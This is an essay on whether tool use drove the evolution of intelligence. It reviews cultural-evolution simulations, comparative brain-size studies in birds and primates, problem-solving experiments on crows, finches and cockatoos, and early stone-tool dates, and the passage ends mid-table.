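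An animal with a brain of size 50 and no knowledge has a 25% risk of dying. If its brain is full of knowledge and *λ* = 1, the risk falls to about 9%. A large brain is therefore a burden until the animal acquires knowledge.

Whether copying is better than learning alone depends on how much others know. With *ζ* = 0.5, the same animal acquires 25 units of knowledge on average by learning alone. If *τ* = 0.9, copying an adult that knows 40 units yields 36, but copying one that knows 20 yields 18. Copying is therefore better only after some animal has made enough discoveries. Even then, some knowledge is lost each time unless learners choose knowledgeable animals to copy and occasionally surpass them.

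Muthukrishna and colleagues simulated 50 groups of ten animals, all of which initially learned alone, for 200,000 generations under many combinations of the fixed quantities. Under most combinations, the animals continued to learn mainly by themselves. Where they came to rely on learning from others, brain size and group size had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.42 among the solitary learners. In real primates, the correlation is between 0.48 and 0.61.

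A human-like take-off, in which a group knows more than any member could plausibly discover alone, was much rarer. It required almost perfect copying, although 85% fidelity could be enough if the population began as social learners. It also required that knowledge improve survival substantially, that ancestors already be fairly good at learning alone, and that knowledgeable individuals have only a slight breeding advantage. When that advantage was large, selection produced large-brained solitary learners, and these populations often died out.

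Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, also found in separate simulations that culture and brain size could drive each other upwards. This was more likely when some copied behaviours helped the individual and others helped the group, and it could then happen at various levels of competition between groups.

The simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues also connects the first and third views. When social learners spread through a population, brains at first shrink, because copying knowledge takes less brainpower than discovering it. After social learners take over, brains grow again, because there is now more to learn than a small brain can hold, so other animals' knowledge complements ability instead of substituting for it.

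The evidence for this model is mixed. Primate species with larger brains have longer childhoods, with a correlation of 0.61. Among simulated species with a moderate reliance on social learning, the closest match to most primates, the correlation was −0.08. Muthukrishna and colleagues point out that the period they simulated is closer to adolescence, so the comparison is imperfect. The model treats knowledge as a single quantity, so it can't separate the effect of tools from that of any other useful skill. It also assumes that animals with larger brains learn better on their own, so it can't show that culture selects for general ability.

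Culture isn't necessary for large brains. Most octopuses live alone, and many cephalopods, the group that also includes squid and cuttlefish, eat their own kind and die after breeding once. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues compared 79 species in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026). Species living on or near the seafloor had larger brains for their body size than those in open water, but sociable species did not have larger brains than solitary ones. The seafloor has more food and more varied prey, and either could explain the difference. An earlier model by Muthukrishna, who also worked on this study, allows for the result because it includes solitary learning in rich surroundings as a route to large brains. This breadth also makes the model harder to refute with brain sizes alone.

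### A rival view or a set of conditions

This view conflicts with the other three only if those are meant to apply everywhere. In the earlier payoff model, competition, variety and culture help determine whether a tool complements ability or substitutes for it. Tools can drive intelligence where problems keep changing and skills accumulate, but they replace it where a device such as a lever solves the whole problem. Where social rivalry has already made animals clever, tool use may begin as a by-product of that intelligence and remain one unless the tools lead to new problems.

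Supporters of this view could explain any result after the fact. If a tool-using species turned out to be clever, they could say its world was varied enough, and if it didn't, they could say it lacked rivals or culture. The view is testable only if they specify the conditions in advance.

The test proposed for the first view, which compares simulated agents raised with and without tools, could test this view too if experimenters ran it in worlds with and without rivals, variety and learning from others. If the lever raised unaided ability as much as the boxes did, the surrounding conditions would not matter much. The view would also be wrong about tools if the conditions alone produced the gains. For example, if agents scored 40 when raised alone and 60 when raised among rivals, with or without tools, then rivalry would have made them more capable and the tools would have added nothing.

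The strongest evidence from nature against this view would be a solitary animal with few competitors and one unchanging tool technique that still did better than its close relatives on many problems that don't involve tools. Such an animal would have become more intelligent while living with something very like the lever.

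## Whether tool-using species have larger brains

Tool-using species should have larger brains if tools drove the growth of intelligence, or if tool use is a by-product of intelligence. Only the view that outside resources replace inner ability suggests they should have smaller ones. Biologists have looked for a link between tool use and brain size in hundreds of bird and primate species. Most studies have found one, though it is usually weak, and some have found none.

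### How a comparative study works

Nobody has given every bird species the same intelligence test, so biologists count published reports of what birds do. Ornithology journals print short notes about unusual behaviour, and Louis Lefebvre's laboratory at McGill University has collected thousands of them. In *Tools and Brains in Birds*, Lefebvre, Nicolakakis and Boire (2002) searched this collection and the specialist literature for birds that use tools to get food or water. They separated true tools, which the bird holds in its beak or foot, such as a stone a vulture uses to break an egg, from borderline tools, which it doesn't hold, such as a rock a gull drops a shell on.

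Raw counts favour animals that scientists watch closely. Overington, Morand-Ferron and colleagues (2009), in *Technical innovations drive the relationship between innovativeness and residual brain size*, counted innovations, meaning new foods or new ways of getting food. The number of papers about a bird family accounted for 75% of the variation in reported innovations. They therefore predicted each family's count from its number of papers and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted counts. This correction can remove too much. Scientists write a lot about New Caledonian crows because the crows use tools, so some of the extra reports reflect a real difference.

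Brain size needs a similar correction, because *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* notes that bigger bodies need more brain tissue for sensing and movement. In data on 2,062 bird species from *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, brain size rises with roughly the 0.6 power of body size. A bird twice as heavy as another therefore typically has about 1.5 times as much brain. Relative brain size is what remains after allowing for this:

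relative brain size = log(actual brain size) − log(brain size expected for that body size)

A bird whose brain weighs 6 grams when 4 is typical for its body size has the same relative brain size as one whose brain weighs 3 grams when 2 is typical.

Shared ancestry is harder to handle. Suppose ten species of crow have large brains and use tools, and ten species of pigeon have small brains and don't. The crows may all have inherited both traits from one ancestor, in which case the 20 species show only a single difference between two lineages. The method of independent contrasts compares the two branches at each fork in the family tree and checks whether the one with larger brains also has more tool use. A newer method, phylogenetic generalised least squares, keeps each species as a data point but allows for close relatives departing from the overall trend in similar ways, so ten crows count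 for less than ten distantly related birds.

Researchers must also choose what to measure in the brain. Whole-brain volume is available for the most species, but it is a rough guide to what a brain can do. *Bird brains* reports that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* reports that neurons also become less dense as brains get larger, so twice the volume doesn't mean twice the neurons. Some studies therefore measure single regions, neuron counts or surface folding.

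### Tool users among birds

Lefebvre, Nicolakakis and Boire found 39 cases of true tool use and 86 of borderline tool use, in 104 species. On a scale where the average bird scores zero, relative brain size averaged 1.06 in the true cases and 0.58 in the borderline ones. The difference is about 0.6 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about three times in a thousand (p = 0.003).

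This comparison treats every case as separate evidence, even though the American crow appears three times among the true tool users and 28 of the 39 true cases come from two related groups of songbirds. For 64 of the 125 cases, Lefebvre and colleagues had no brain measurement for the species and used the average for its relatives. The difference remained statistically significant when they kept one case per genus (p = 0.017) and when they left out the species with estimated brain sizes (p = 0.009), but neither check fully corrects for shared ancestry.

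They made that correction in a second analysis, which compared large groups of related birds. The table gives the correlation between the number of true tool-use reports in a group and the relative size of the brain or one of its regions.

| Brain measure | Groups of birds | Before correcting for ancestry | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neostriatum | 17 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Hyperstriatum ventrale | 17 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
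| Striatopallidal complex | 17 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Wulst | 17 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Whole brain | 35 | 0.49 | 0.39 |

The neostriatum and hyperstriatum ventrale function similarly to the mammalian neocortex. The sizes of both regions correlate strongly with tool use, but the regional data come from only 32 species. The two sizes also correlate with each other at 0.99, so the study can hardly show which region matters.

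The whole-brain result is less stable. Once the analysis corrected for ancestry and accounted for innovation rate, brain size no longer predicted tool use. It did again when Lefebvre and colleagues left out the fork in the family tree between two suborders of perching birds, one with 28 cases of true tool use and the other with none. They reported both versions because including the fork broke an assumption of the statistical test, while excluding it hid a real difference.

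Overington and colleagues studied which kinds of innovation are associated with large brains in birds. They sorted 2,182 reports from 76 bird families without looking at the species names. After correction for ancestry, the variety of a family's technical innovations explained 13.4% of the variation in relative brain size, while the number of times its members had tried a new food explained only 3%. This suggests that technical skill, rather than a flexible diet, is the main correlate of brain size. But most technical innovations don't involve tools. Examples include stealing food from other animals and, in one house sparrow's case, triggering the sensor that opened a bus station door. New uses of true tools were reported in only seven families.

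*Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a survey by Sol and colleagues that linked innovation to both larger brains and more neurons in the pallium, the outer part of the forebrain. Neuron count is a more direct measure of processing capacity than brain volume, but this result also concerns innovation in general rather than tool use specifically.

Iwaniuk, Lefebvre and Wylie (2009), in *The Comparative Approach and Brain–Behaviour Relationships*, found that tool use in birds is linked to the folding of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. They measured folding by dividing the length of the cerebellum's folded surface in cross-section by the length of its outer outline. Folding can differ from volume, as in parrots, which have small but highly folded cerebella. Folding explained 24% of the variation in true tool use between groups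 of birds, and 14% after correction for ancestry. The volume of the cerebellum showed no significant link with tool use, and neither measure was linked to the use of borderline tools.

Iwaniuk and colleagues suggest that the cerebellum contributes to thinking as well as movement, but say the details are unclear. Moving a probe inside a crevice requires precise timing and combining sight with touch, so the folding of the cerebellum may reflect skill with the beak more than general ability.

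### Primates and the general factor

Simon Reader and Kevin Laland applied the same approach to primates in 2002. They collected 607 reports of tool use, along with reports of innovation and of learning from others. Lefebvre reviews their results in *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds* (2013). All three behaviours were more common in primates with a larger neocortex, and brain size explained 13–18% of the variation (a correlation of about 0.4) after correction for ancestry.

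Although there are 607 reports, the primate evidence comes largely from two lineages that became frequent tool users. Chimpanzees, orangutans and capuchins account for 96% of the tool use. Chimpanzees and orangutans are both great apes, while capuchins have been evolving separately from apes for more than 40 million years.

Reader, Hager and Laland derived their 2011 general intelligence factor from principal components analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of measures that capture the most variation between species. All five measures of intelligence, from tool use to tactical deception, correlated with one component. Three measures of lifestyle (diet breadth, the share of fruit in the diet and group size) correlated with another. Lefebvre points out that the behaviours did not divide into social and technical kinds, as they should if each kind had its own specialised faculty.

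The factor supports the weakest step in the view that tools drove intelligence, the step from skill with tools to ability at other things. But all five measures are counts of published reports, so a closely studied species is likely to score well on all of them. Correcting for research effort reduces this problem, and chimpanzees and orangutans still score far above other primates. Their scores create a different problem, because one or two species that score very high on every measure can produce a common factor even if the measures are unrelated across all the other species. The link with laboratory performance, which holds across nine kinds of test and 24 genera, is therefore better evidence of a general ability than the factor alone.

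### Studies that found no difference

*Play behaviour, not tool using, relates to brain mass* (Kaplan, 2020) compared 26 Australian bird species that use tools with 48 that don't. The ratio of log brain mass to log body mass averaged 0.198 for tool users and 0.174 for the others, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.64). Species that play averaged 0.28 and those that don't averaged 0.10 (p < 0.0001), and species that play socially scored highest. Kaplan argues that earlier studies may have mistaken an effect of play for an effect of tool use, because many of the tool users they tested also play.

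The sample is too large for its size alone to explain the result. A 95% confidence interval for the difference between tool users and other species runs from about −0.08 to 0.13, which excludes a difference as large as the 0.18 for play but not a smaller one. By a rough calculation that ignores ancestry, a study of this size would detect a gap of 0.6 standard deviations, like the one between true and borderline tool users, about two-thirds of the time.

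Kaplan's definition of tool use probably matters more. The list of tool users includes the laughing kookaburra and the tawny frogmouth, which batter prey against hard surfaces. Lefebvre and colleagues classed this as borderline tool use. Combining borderline and true tool users would hide a difference in brain size that exists only for true tool users. The list of non-users includes 17 parrots and cockatoos, a group with large brains. This is fair evidence that a large brain doesn't guarantee tool use, but the study did not correct for ancestry, so it counts these related birds as 17 separate cases.

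The measure of brain size also does not fully remove the effect of body size. Suppose a typical bird's brain mass is 0.1 times its body mass to the power 0.6, with both in grams. A typical 100-gram bird then scores 0.10 and a typical 1,000-gram bird scores 0.27, although neither has an unusually large brain for its size. That gap is nearly as wide as the one Kaplan found for play. The species that play and those that don't had similar average body masses, but the second group included many tiny songbirds, and a few heavy birds such as the wedge-tailed eagle raised its average. Body size could therefore explain part of the play result, and it could also have hidden or exaggerated a difference between tool users and other birds.

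The second null result comes from the crow genus, which includes ravens. Jønsson, Fabre and Irestedt (2012), in *Brains, tools, innovation and biogeography in crows and ravens*, built a family tree of all 40 species, ten of which have been recorded using tools. They had brain measurements for about 30 species and, after correcting for shared ancestry, found no link between relative brain size and either tool use (p = 0.67) or innovation (p = 0.69).

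The small sample is a serious limitation. Even if all ten tool users were among the 30 species with brain data, the study would have only about a 30% chance of detecting a gap of 0.6 standard deviations. Crows also differ little from one another in relative brain size, which makes any link with tool use harder to find. Jønsson and colleagues conclude that all crows probably have brains capable of tool use, and that which of them use tools depends on circumstances. Their result is compatible with a link between tool use and brain size across birds as a whole, but it does not support the idea that tool use enlarged the brain within this genus.

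A third result is harder to explain by small numbers or narrow variation. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* reports almost no correlation between brain size and technical innovation (r = −0.005) in 144 species that people had introduced to new regions. With a sample that large, a true correlation above about 0.16 is unlikely, whereas the 13.4% found by Overington and colleagues corresponds to a correlation of 0.37. But the paper reports simple correlations, and people may have tended to introduce adaptable species, so the result may not apply to birds in general.

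### Doubts about brain size

In 2007 Susan Healy and Candy Rowe published a critical review of research linking brain size to behaviour. They warned that combining measurements from different sources introduces error, and that freezing, drying or preserving a brain can change its size. Overington and colleagues responded by repeating their analysis with 1,197 species for which one person had measured the space inside the skull, using the same method each time, and they reached the same conclusions.

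Later work found that the problem extends to choices about the analysis. Hooper, Brett and Thornton (2022), in *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size*, found substantial disagreement among published brain measurements for more than 1,000 bird species. They then studied crows and related birds with several reasonable statistical models. In a model that measured environmental variation by temperature, the variation had no link with brain size, and resident species had larger brains than nomadic ones. With a broader measure of climate, environmental variation predicted brain size but movement did not. The second model covered 46 species instead of 59, so the change of sample may have contributed to the difference. Hooper and colleagues did not test tool use, but doing so requires the same kinds of choice.

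Even the usual correction for body size can mislead. Let *T* be a trait that might favour large brains, such as tool use, *B* brain size and *S* body size. If *r* is the correlation between two of them, the effect of the trait on brain size after correction for body size is

(*r*<sub>TB</sub> − *r*<sub>TS</sub> × *r*<sub>BS</sub>) / (1 − *r*<sub>TS</sub>²)

with all three on a standard scale. Across the studies collected in *Controlling for body size leads to inferential biases in the biological sciences*, the typical correlation was 0.94 between brain and body size, 0.40 between the trait and brain size, and 0.38 between the trait and body size. With these values the effect shrinks from 0.40 to 0.05. If the trait's correlation with body size were 0.45, the effect would turn slightly negative.

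Correcting for body size is right if large animals merely happen to use tools more often. It is wrong if selection for a better brain also produced a larger body, because the correction then removes part of the effect researchers are looking for. Skipping the correction does not work for birds. Lefebvre notes that their tool use and innovation do not correlate with absolute brain size, because ostriches, emus and turkeys have big brains but few reported innovations.

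The counts are also open to doubt, since a bird with no reported innovations may never have needed to innovate where anyone was watching. Ostriches and emus belong to the palaeognaths, an ancient group of birds with small brains for their size. Yet *Palaeognath birds innovate to solve a novel foraging problem* (2025) found that some palaeognaths could innovate when researchers gave them a new problem.

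Defenders of the method reply that innovation counts agree with experiments. Bird families with more reported innovations make fewer errors when an experimenter reverses which of two choices earns food, and the counts also match problem-solving in five West Indian species. Lefebvre adds that researchers have examined 13 possible biases and can correct for the main ones. Reporting habits are therefore unlikely to have produced the whole pattern. Random measurement errors can't easily explain why so many studies find a correlation, because such errors tend to weaken one. But none of this establishes how much a larger brain adds to general ability, and *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a 2025 review, still calls the idea that brain size predicts general ability "highly controversial".

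### Which came first

The bristle-thighed curlew, a shorebird, throws pieces of coral at albatross eggs to break them. Its brain is slightly small for a bird of its weight, but larger relative to body weight than those of the other species measured in its group. Perhaps throwing coral favoured curlews with better brains, or perhaps a better brain came first and made throwing possible. Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that a sensitive bill and life on islands encouraged the bird to use its bill flexibly, which could have favoured both a better brain and tool use.

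The same three explanations could explain every positive result in birds and primates. A common cause would not need to be very strong. If reliance on hidden food had a correlation of 0.6 with both brain size and tool use, and brain size and tool use did not directly affect each other, they would still have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Brain size would then explain 13% of the variation in tool use, about as much as the primate studies found. Overington and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that innovation may be a by-product of selection for other mental abilities.

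Using the crow family tree, Jønsson and colleagues date the origin of the genus to about 17.5 million years ago and conclude that its ancestor already had a large brain. Only some of that ancestor's descendants use tools, so the large brain probably came before tool use in crows. Tool use could still have enlarged the brain further in one species. Other researchers have described the New Caledonian crow's brain as extraordinarily large, but they made the comparison before anyone had a complete family tree to correct for ancestry.

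A dated tree could also support a more general test of whether large brains or tool use came first. Researchers would estimate whether lineages gained tool use more often when their brains were already large, as expected if brains came first, and whether they gained large brains more often when they already used tools, as expected if tools came first. A common cause could produce both patterns, so the model would have to include likely candidates such as diet and play.

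This test needs many separate origins of tool use, but the known cases cluster in a few branches of the bird and primate family trees. One species wrongly listed as a non-user could shift the estimate. Hooper and colleagues recommend instead testing what closely related species can do.

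## Whether tool-using animals solve other problems better

If dependence on tools selects for general ability, a tool-using species should do better than its relatives even on problems that don't involve tools. Experimenters can test this by giving the species and its relatives the same tasks.

### Why close relatives make a sharper test

Distantly related species differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to show whether tool users solve problems better. In *Flexibility in Problem Solving and Tool Use* (2011), Auersperg, von Bayern and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows and kea, a parrot from New Zealand, a box with four ways to get food out, two of which needed a tool. The two species explored the box very differently and have different bodies, so a bird that does well may be bolder or physically better suited to the task rather than cleverer.

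Close relatives share most of their ancestry, and often their build and habitat. Woodpecker finches and small tree finches both live on Santa Cruz Island in the Galápagos and dig out hidden insects, but only woodpecker finches use tools. An earlier comparison of woodpecker finches with distantly related tool users had suggested that their ability to solve physical problems evolved along with tool use. But without testing a close relative that doesn't use tools, nobody could tell whether the ability was special to the tool user.

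A tool-using species with a specialised advantage would do better than a species that doesn't use tools on physical problems, such as judging which stick will pull food closer, but no better at learning which colour hides food. One with a general advantage would do better at both. Some woodpecker finches never use tools, so researchers can also compare users with non-users within the species. If the advantage is inherited, all woodpecker finches should have it, but if it comes from practice, only the tool users should.

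Comparing one pair of species can't show whether tool use makes the difference, because the two may differ in other ways. Woodpecker finches, for instance, also specialise more in concealed prey. Such differences are less likely to explain a result that holds across several unrelated pairs, but Teschke and colleagues had only two. If tools made no difference, the tool user would still do better in about half of all pairs, but it would do better in all five of five pairs only about 3% of the time.

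### Crows and finches on the same tasks

*Sometimes tool use is not the key* (Teschke, Cartmill and colleagues, 2011) tested the finches first. The 2013 study then gave three of the four tasks to New Caledonian crows and to carrion crows, which don't habitually use tools. It grouped a few hooded crows, which are very closely related to carrion crows, with the carrion crows.

In the cane task, two hooked canes lay under a clear lid. Food lay inside the hook of one and outside the hook of the other, so only the first would drag food out. A bird passed if it chose correctly at least 15 times in two consecutive blocks of ten trials. The seesaw task was also a physical problem, but the bird had no tool to handle. It perched on one of two levers to tilt a platform, and the food rolled towards the bird unless a hole lay in the way.

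The other two tasks measured general learning. In one, the bird learned which of two coloured lids covered food, and the experimenters then switched the colours. In the other, it had to work out how to push up the lid of a box. The table gives the number of birds that succeeded. In the colour task, a bird succeeded if it relearned after the switch.

| Task | New Caledonian crows (tool users) | Carrion and hooded crows | Woodpecker finches (tool users) | Small tree finches |
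|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cane | 5 of 8 | 0 of 7 | 8 of 12 | 6 of 6 |
| Seesaw | – | – | 2 of 12 | 5 of 6 |
| Colour reversal | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 15 of 16 | 8 of 8 |
| Box | 5 of 8 | 6 of 9 | 8 of 18 | 0 of 8 |

The crow results fit the idea of a specialised advantage. New Caledonian crows did better with the canes (p = 0.026), but the two groups learned the colours at similar speeds before and after the switch, and similar proportions of each group opened the box.

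The finches don't fit the idea that tool users solve other problems better. Small tree finches, which don't use tools, were clearly better at the seesaw than the tool-using woodpecker finches (p = 0.013), and all six passed the cane task. They also made fewer errors after the colours switched, though two backup analyses supported this only weakly. Woodpecker finches were better only at opening the box. They touched it nearly twice as often, so persistence may explain their success. Strength probably doesn't, because four small tree finches opened a version with clear sides and an opaque lid, two of them in under 40 seconds, when it was given to five of those that had failed.

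Practice with tools made no clear difference. Five of the six tool-using woodpecker finches passed the cane task, compared with three of the six that didn't use tools. That difference is in the expected direction, but chance could easily produce it in groups of six.

Teschke and colleagues suggest that the two pairs gave different results because New Caledonian crows make more varied and elaborate tools than woodpecker finches do. This is plausible because harder tool use should select more strongly for skill. But with only two pairs, almost any difference between crows and finches could explain the results.

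### How much the cane task can show

The New Caledonian crows' advantage depends on very few birds. If one more of them had failed, the p-value would have been about 0.08, and if one carrion crow had passed, it would have been about 0.12. The lack of a difference on the other tasks is no more certain. By a rough calculation, a comparison between groups of eight would detect a difference of one standard deviation slightly less than half the time, so the tests could have missed a moderate general advantage, though the raw counts don't suggest one.

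Carrion crows are wary of new food, which can make them look like slow learners, but in this study they approached the apparatus and touched the canes about as quickly as the New Caledonian crows. In a separate test with a new toy ball, the New Caledonian crows were, if anything, slower to touch it. Upbringing is harder to rule out as an influence on the results. Most of the New Caledonian crows had grown up in the wild, while the carrion crows were hand-raised, and Teschke and colleagues couldn't say which group this would favour.

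A more serious problem is that the cane task resembles tool use. New Caledonian crows make hooked sticks, so they may have passed because handling a hooked stick took less of their attention, much as great apes learned to avoid a trap more easily with their fingers than with a tool. The small tree finches are evidence against this, because they don't use tools and all passed. But their success also makes the carrion crows' complete failure seem odd, and Teschke and colleagues were surprised that such a large-brained bird did worse than a finch. The crows never received the seesaw task, so the study can't separate better physical reasoning from familiarity with sticks.

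It wasn't clear that the successful crows understood how a hook works, either. They then tried four rearranged versions of the problem, with up to 20 trials at each. None of the five passed the first version, and two passed the second. One had fallen ill by the third version, which three passed, and none passed the last. They may have learned a visual cue that stopped working when the layout changed.

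Failure is also hard to interpret. *Decision-making flexibility in New Caledonian crows, young children and adult humans* points out that humans failed a version of a standard trap test in which the trap was upside down and harmless. Researchers had treated that test as a key measure of causal understanding.

### Rooks, cockatoos and a cow

Some animals that don't depend on tools in the wild use them well in captivity. In 2009 Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery gave hand-raised rooks a vertical tube containing a worm on a platform that tipped if a stone fell on it. *SMART ROOKS USE TOOLS*, a summary of the experiments, describes how the birds chose stones that fitted the tube and used a stick when they had no stones. When they needed one tool to reach another, every bird succeeded on the first trial, and the overall success rate was nearly 97%. The rooks also removed side branches from sticks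 and bent straight wire into hooks.

In a University of Cambridge statement, Emery called the rooks' hooks the first unambiguous evidence of insight in an animal, because the birds had never made one before. They had, however, used a ready-made hook. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* quotes a more cautious passage in which the researchers concede that rooks might have chained together actions rewarded in earlier tasks. In another experiment, four rooks dropped stones into water until they could reach a worm. Seeing the worm come closer might have rewarded them for each stone they dropped.

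The rooks' skill might also be left over from ancestors that did use tools. Giri and Garcia‐Pelegrin (2025), in *Opportunistic Tool Use by Two Unexpected Corvid Species*, report that Sunda crows and house crows at Singapore Zoo pulled food out of containers with a hooked stick. They discuss two explanations for such scattered cases. Corvids may have had a tool-using ancestor, or the whole family may share a general physical intelligence, perhaps built on hiding food, that leads to tool use only where conditions call for it.

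Studying Goffin's cockatoos avoids part of this difficulty because these parrots nest in existing tree holes, so they don't inherit routines for bending twigs into nests. By 2017, researchers had made more than 1,800 recordings of them in the wild and seen no tool use. In *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*, Laumer, Bugnyar and colleagues (2017) gave 13 captive cockatoos a straight pipe cleaner and a basket of food at the bottom of a tube. No bird solved the problem on its first trial. Three eventually bent hooks, two of them after experience with ready-made hooks. The third, Moneypenny, made her first successful hook without that experience in her ninth session and succeeded consistently from the sixteenth.

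All 13 cockatoos had made straight stick tools before, but ten of them never made a working hook. Moneypenny's success shows that a bird can invent hook-bending without an inherited routine for it, though she needed many attempts.

Cockatoos can also solve mechanical problems without tools. Auersperg, Kacelnik and von Bayern (2013), in *Explorative Learning and Functional Inferences on a Five-Step Means-Means-End Problem*, gave ten of them a box with five interlocking locks. One bird opened it unaided within five sessions. Five others opened it after watching another bird or being introduced to the locks gradually. When the experimenters changed the order of the locks or stopped some from working, the birds usually adjusted what they did.

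One unexpected tool user is Veronika, a pet cow in the Austrian village of Nötsch. *Flexible use of a multi-purpose tool by a cow*, an announcement from Vienna's University of Veterinary Medicine, describes how Antonio Osuna-Mascaró and Alice Auersperg laid a deck brush in front of her, with the bristles pointing left or right at random. She picked it up with her tongue and scratched herself. She preferred the bristles for her back, using broad strokes, and the handle for her udder and belly, using smaller, more careful ones. Until then, the only solid evidence of an animal using two parts of one tool for different purposes had come from chimpanzees.

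Veronika is a single cow, and scratching oneself is simpler than using a tool on another object. The experiment also didn't measure how well she solves other problems. But cattle don't depend on tools to survive, and in Scientific American's *A tool-using cow is challenging what we know about farm animal intelligence*, Osuna-Mascaró says that he and Auersperg don't think she is "the Einstein of cows". She taught herself with fallen branches, and her owner later gave her sticks and rakes. At 13, she has had far longer to practise than most cattle, and more objects to practise with.

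These animals show that a species can be able to use tools without relying on them in daily life, which favours the by-product view. Relying on tools may still add to the ability. Captive animals have regular meals, safety and a supply of objects, and many have taken part in earlier experiments, so a skilled captive rook is hard to compare with a wild crow that has to find its own sticks. To show that relying on tools adds nothing, researchers would need to give the same tests to rooks and New Caledonian crows with similar upbringings.

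### Betty and the bent wire

In 2002, a captive crow named Betty bent a wire into a hook after her mate flew off with a ready-made one. She used her hook to lift a basket of food out of a vertical tube. Wild crows were known to make hooks from branches, but nobody had seen them make one by bending, so Betty seemed to have invented the method.

Researchers later watched wild-caught crows make tools from natural materials, and most of the birds bent the tools. Laumer and colleagues explain that the birds' techniques closely resembled Betty's. She may therefore have been repeating something her species does routinely. Colbourne and Auersperg reply that she would still have applied the routine to a new material and for a new purpose, since the wild-caught crows bent the handle.

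In experiments, children up to the age of five failed the same task, and most succeeded only at about eight. Presumably five-year-olds can bend a wire but don't realise that the task requires it. A crow that routinely bends its tools might make a hook without needing to realise this. Betty's success is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning than it first appeared, and one bird can't show what is typical of a species.

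### Planning and sequences of tools

In *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* (2009), Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues gave seven captive crows tasks that required up to three tools in sequence. They caution that several mental processes could produce this behaviour. A crow that has learned to value long sticks, for example, might use a short stick to get a long one and only then notice the food.

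In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) made that explanation less likely by placing each stage out of sight of the others. A crow had to remember which apparatus held the useful tool while ignoring a distracting one. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a review of bird cognition, treats the result as conclusive evidence that these crows can plan up to three steps ahead.

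*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* tested whether crows prepare for a particular task. The birds watched an experimenter set up an apparatus and later chose an object to use in it. Three of the four crows changed their choice to suit the apparatus they had seen. The experiment required them to use stones as tools, which nobody has seen wild New Caledonian crows do, so this was not a natural habit. Only four of the nine crows that began the study passed the training, so the result may apply only to the more able birds.

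The same species can be inattentive to how objects work. *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?* found that crows that spontaneously dropped stones to get food ignored the stones' weight. Wild crows cut tools from pandanus leaves, which have barbs along one edge that catch prey only if they point back from the tip. Crows usually hold these tools the right way round, but Teschke and colleagues describe experiments showing that they pay little attention to the barbs. They seem to get the direction right because of how they make the tool.

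The crows can evidently plan, but tool use may not be the reason. Rooks also use one tool to get another. Western scrub-jays, which don't routinely make tools, store food in places where they would otherwise be likely to find none the next morning, whether or not they are hungry at the time. Hiding food could select for planning as readily as making tools could.

### Skill with objects and general ability

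The cane task remains the best experimental evidence that a tool-using bird has better physical skills than its close relatives. However, *Transfer of physical understanding in a non-tool-using parrot* concludes that habitual tool users don't appear to be better at physical problems than other species. In one experiment on moving food past a trap, vervet monkeys, which don't regularly use tools, outperformed chimpanzees. The carrion crows' failure may also not be typical of their close relatives. Smirnova, Bulgakova and colleagues (2024) found in *Hooded crows (Corvus cornix) manufacture objects relative to a mental template* that hooded crows can make objects to match a model they remember.

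On the general learning tasks, the paired tests found only one advantage for a tool user. Woodpecker finches did better at opening the box, perhaps because they were more persistent. But learning which colour hides food and opening a box are only a small part of general ability, and neither study measured memory for places or social skills. At most, the results suggest that demanding tool use may improve skill with sticks and hooks in some species.

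Teschke and colleagues recommend testing several non-users alongside each tool user, avoiding tasks with only two choices, and comparing tasks where birds can move the tool freily with tasks where it is already in place. They also suggest measuring attention, motivation and temperament. Rooks and carrion crows raised alongside New Caledonian crows would be good first comparisons. If the New Caledonian crows did better only when a stick was involved, their advantage would be specialised. If they also did better at remembering places or judging what a rival knows, it would be much more credible that tool use leads to general ability, provided that differences in diet and social life didn't explain the result.

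## Stone tools and brain growth in human evolution

Geologists can date the layers in which the stone tools and skulls of human ancestors are found. Researchers can therefore check whether dependence on tools came before most of the brain's growth, as it should have if tools drove that growth. Comparing living species can't show whether their ancestors acquired tools or larger brains first.

### The dates of tools and brains

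The oldest proposed stone tools come from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya and are about 3.3 million years old. They include unusually large cores, the stones from which a toolmaker strikes flakes, and many show damage from pounding. Archaeologists still dispute this evidence. The next oldest tools belong to the Oldowan, a tradition of sharp flakes and simple cores. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* (Braun, Palcu Rolier and colleagues, 2025) lists the earliest Oldowan sites as Nyayanga in western Kenya, dated to 2.9 to 2.6 million years ago, and Gona and Ledi-Geraru in Ethiopia, both dated to about 2.6 million years ago.

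Namorotukunan, a newly described site east of Lake Turkana in Kenya, has three layers of tools, about 2.75, 2.6 and 2.44 million years old. The layers yielded 1,290 artefacts, mostly sharp flakes and fragments. In every layer the toolmakers favoured chalcedony, a fine-grained stone that breaks predictably. One bone from the middle layer has butchery marks. The technique hardly changed in 300,000 years, or about 13,000 generations, even though the region became much drier. Other sites of this age preserve tools from only a single moment, so Namorotukunan is better evidence that toolmaking was a lasting habit.

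A little under 1.8 million years ago, toolmakers began to produce Acheulean handaxes, which they shaped on both faces. Composite tools, such as a stone point glued to a wooden shaft, came much later. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places them with the late Acheulean, between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. The table sets the tools beside brain volumes from *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* and *Why did the human brain size evolve?*

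| Years ago | Tools | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million | Lomekwi 3 | *Australopithecus*: about 450 |
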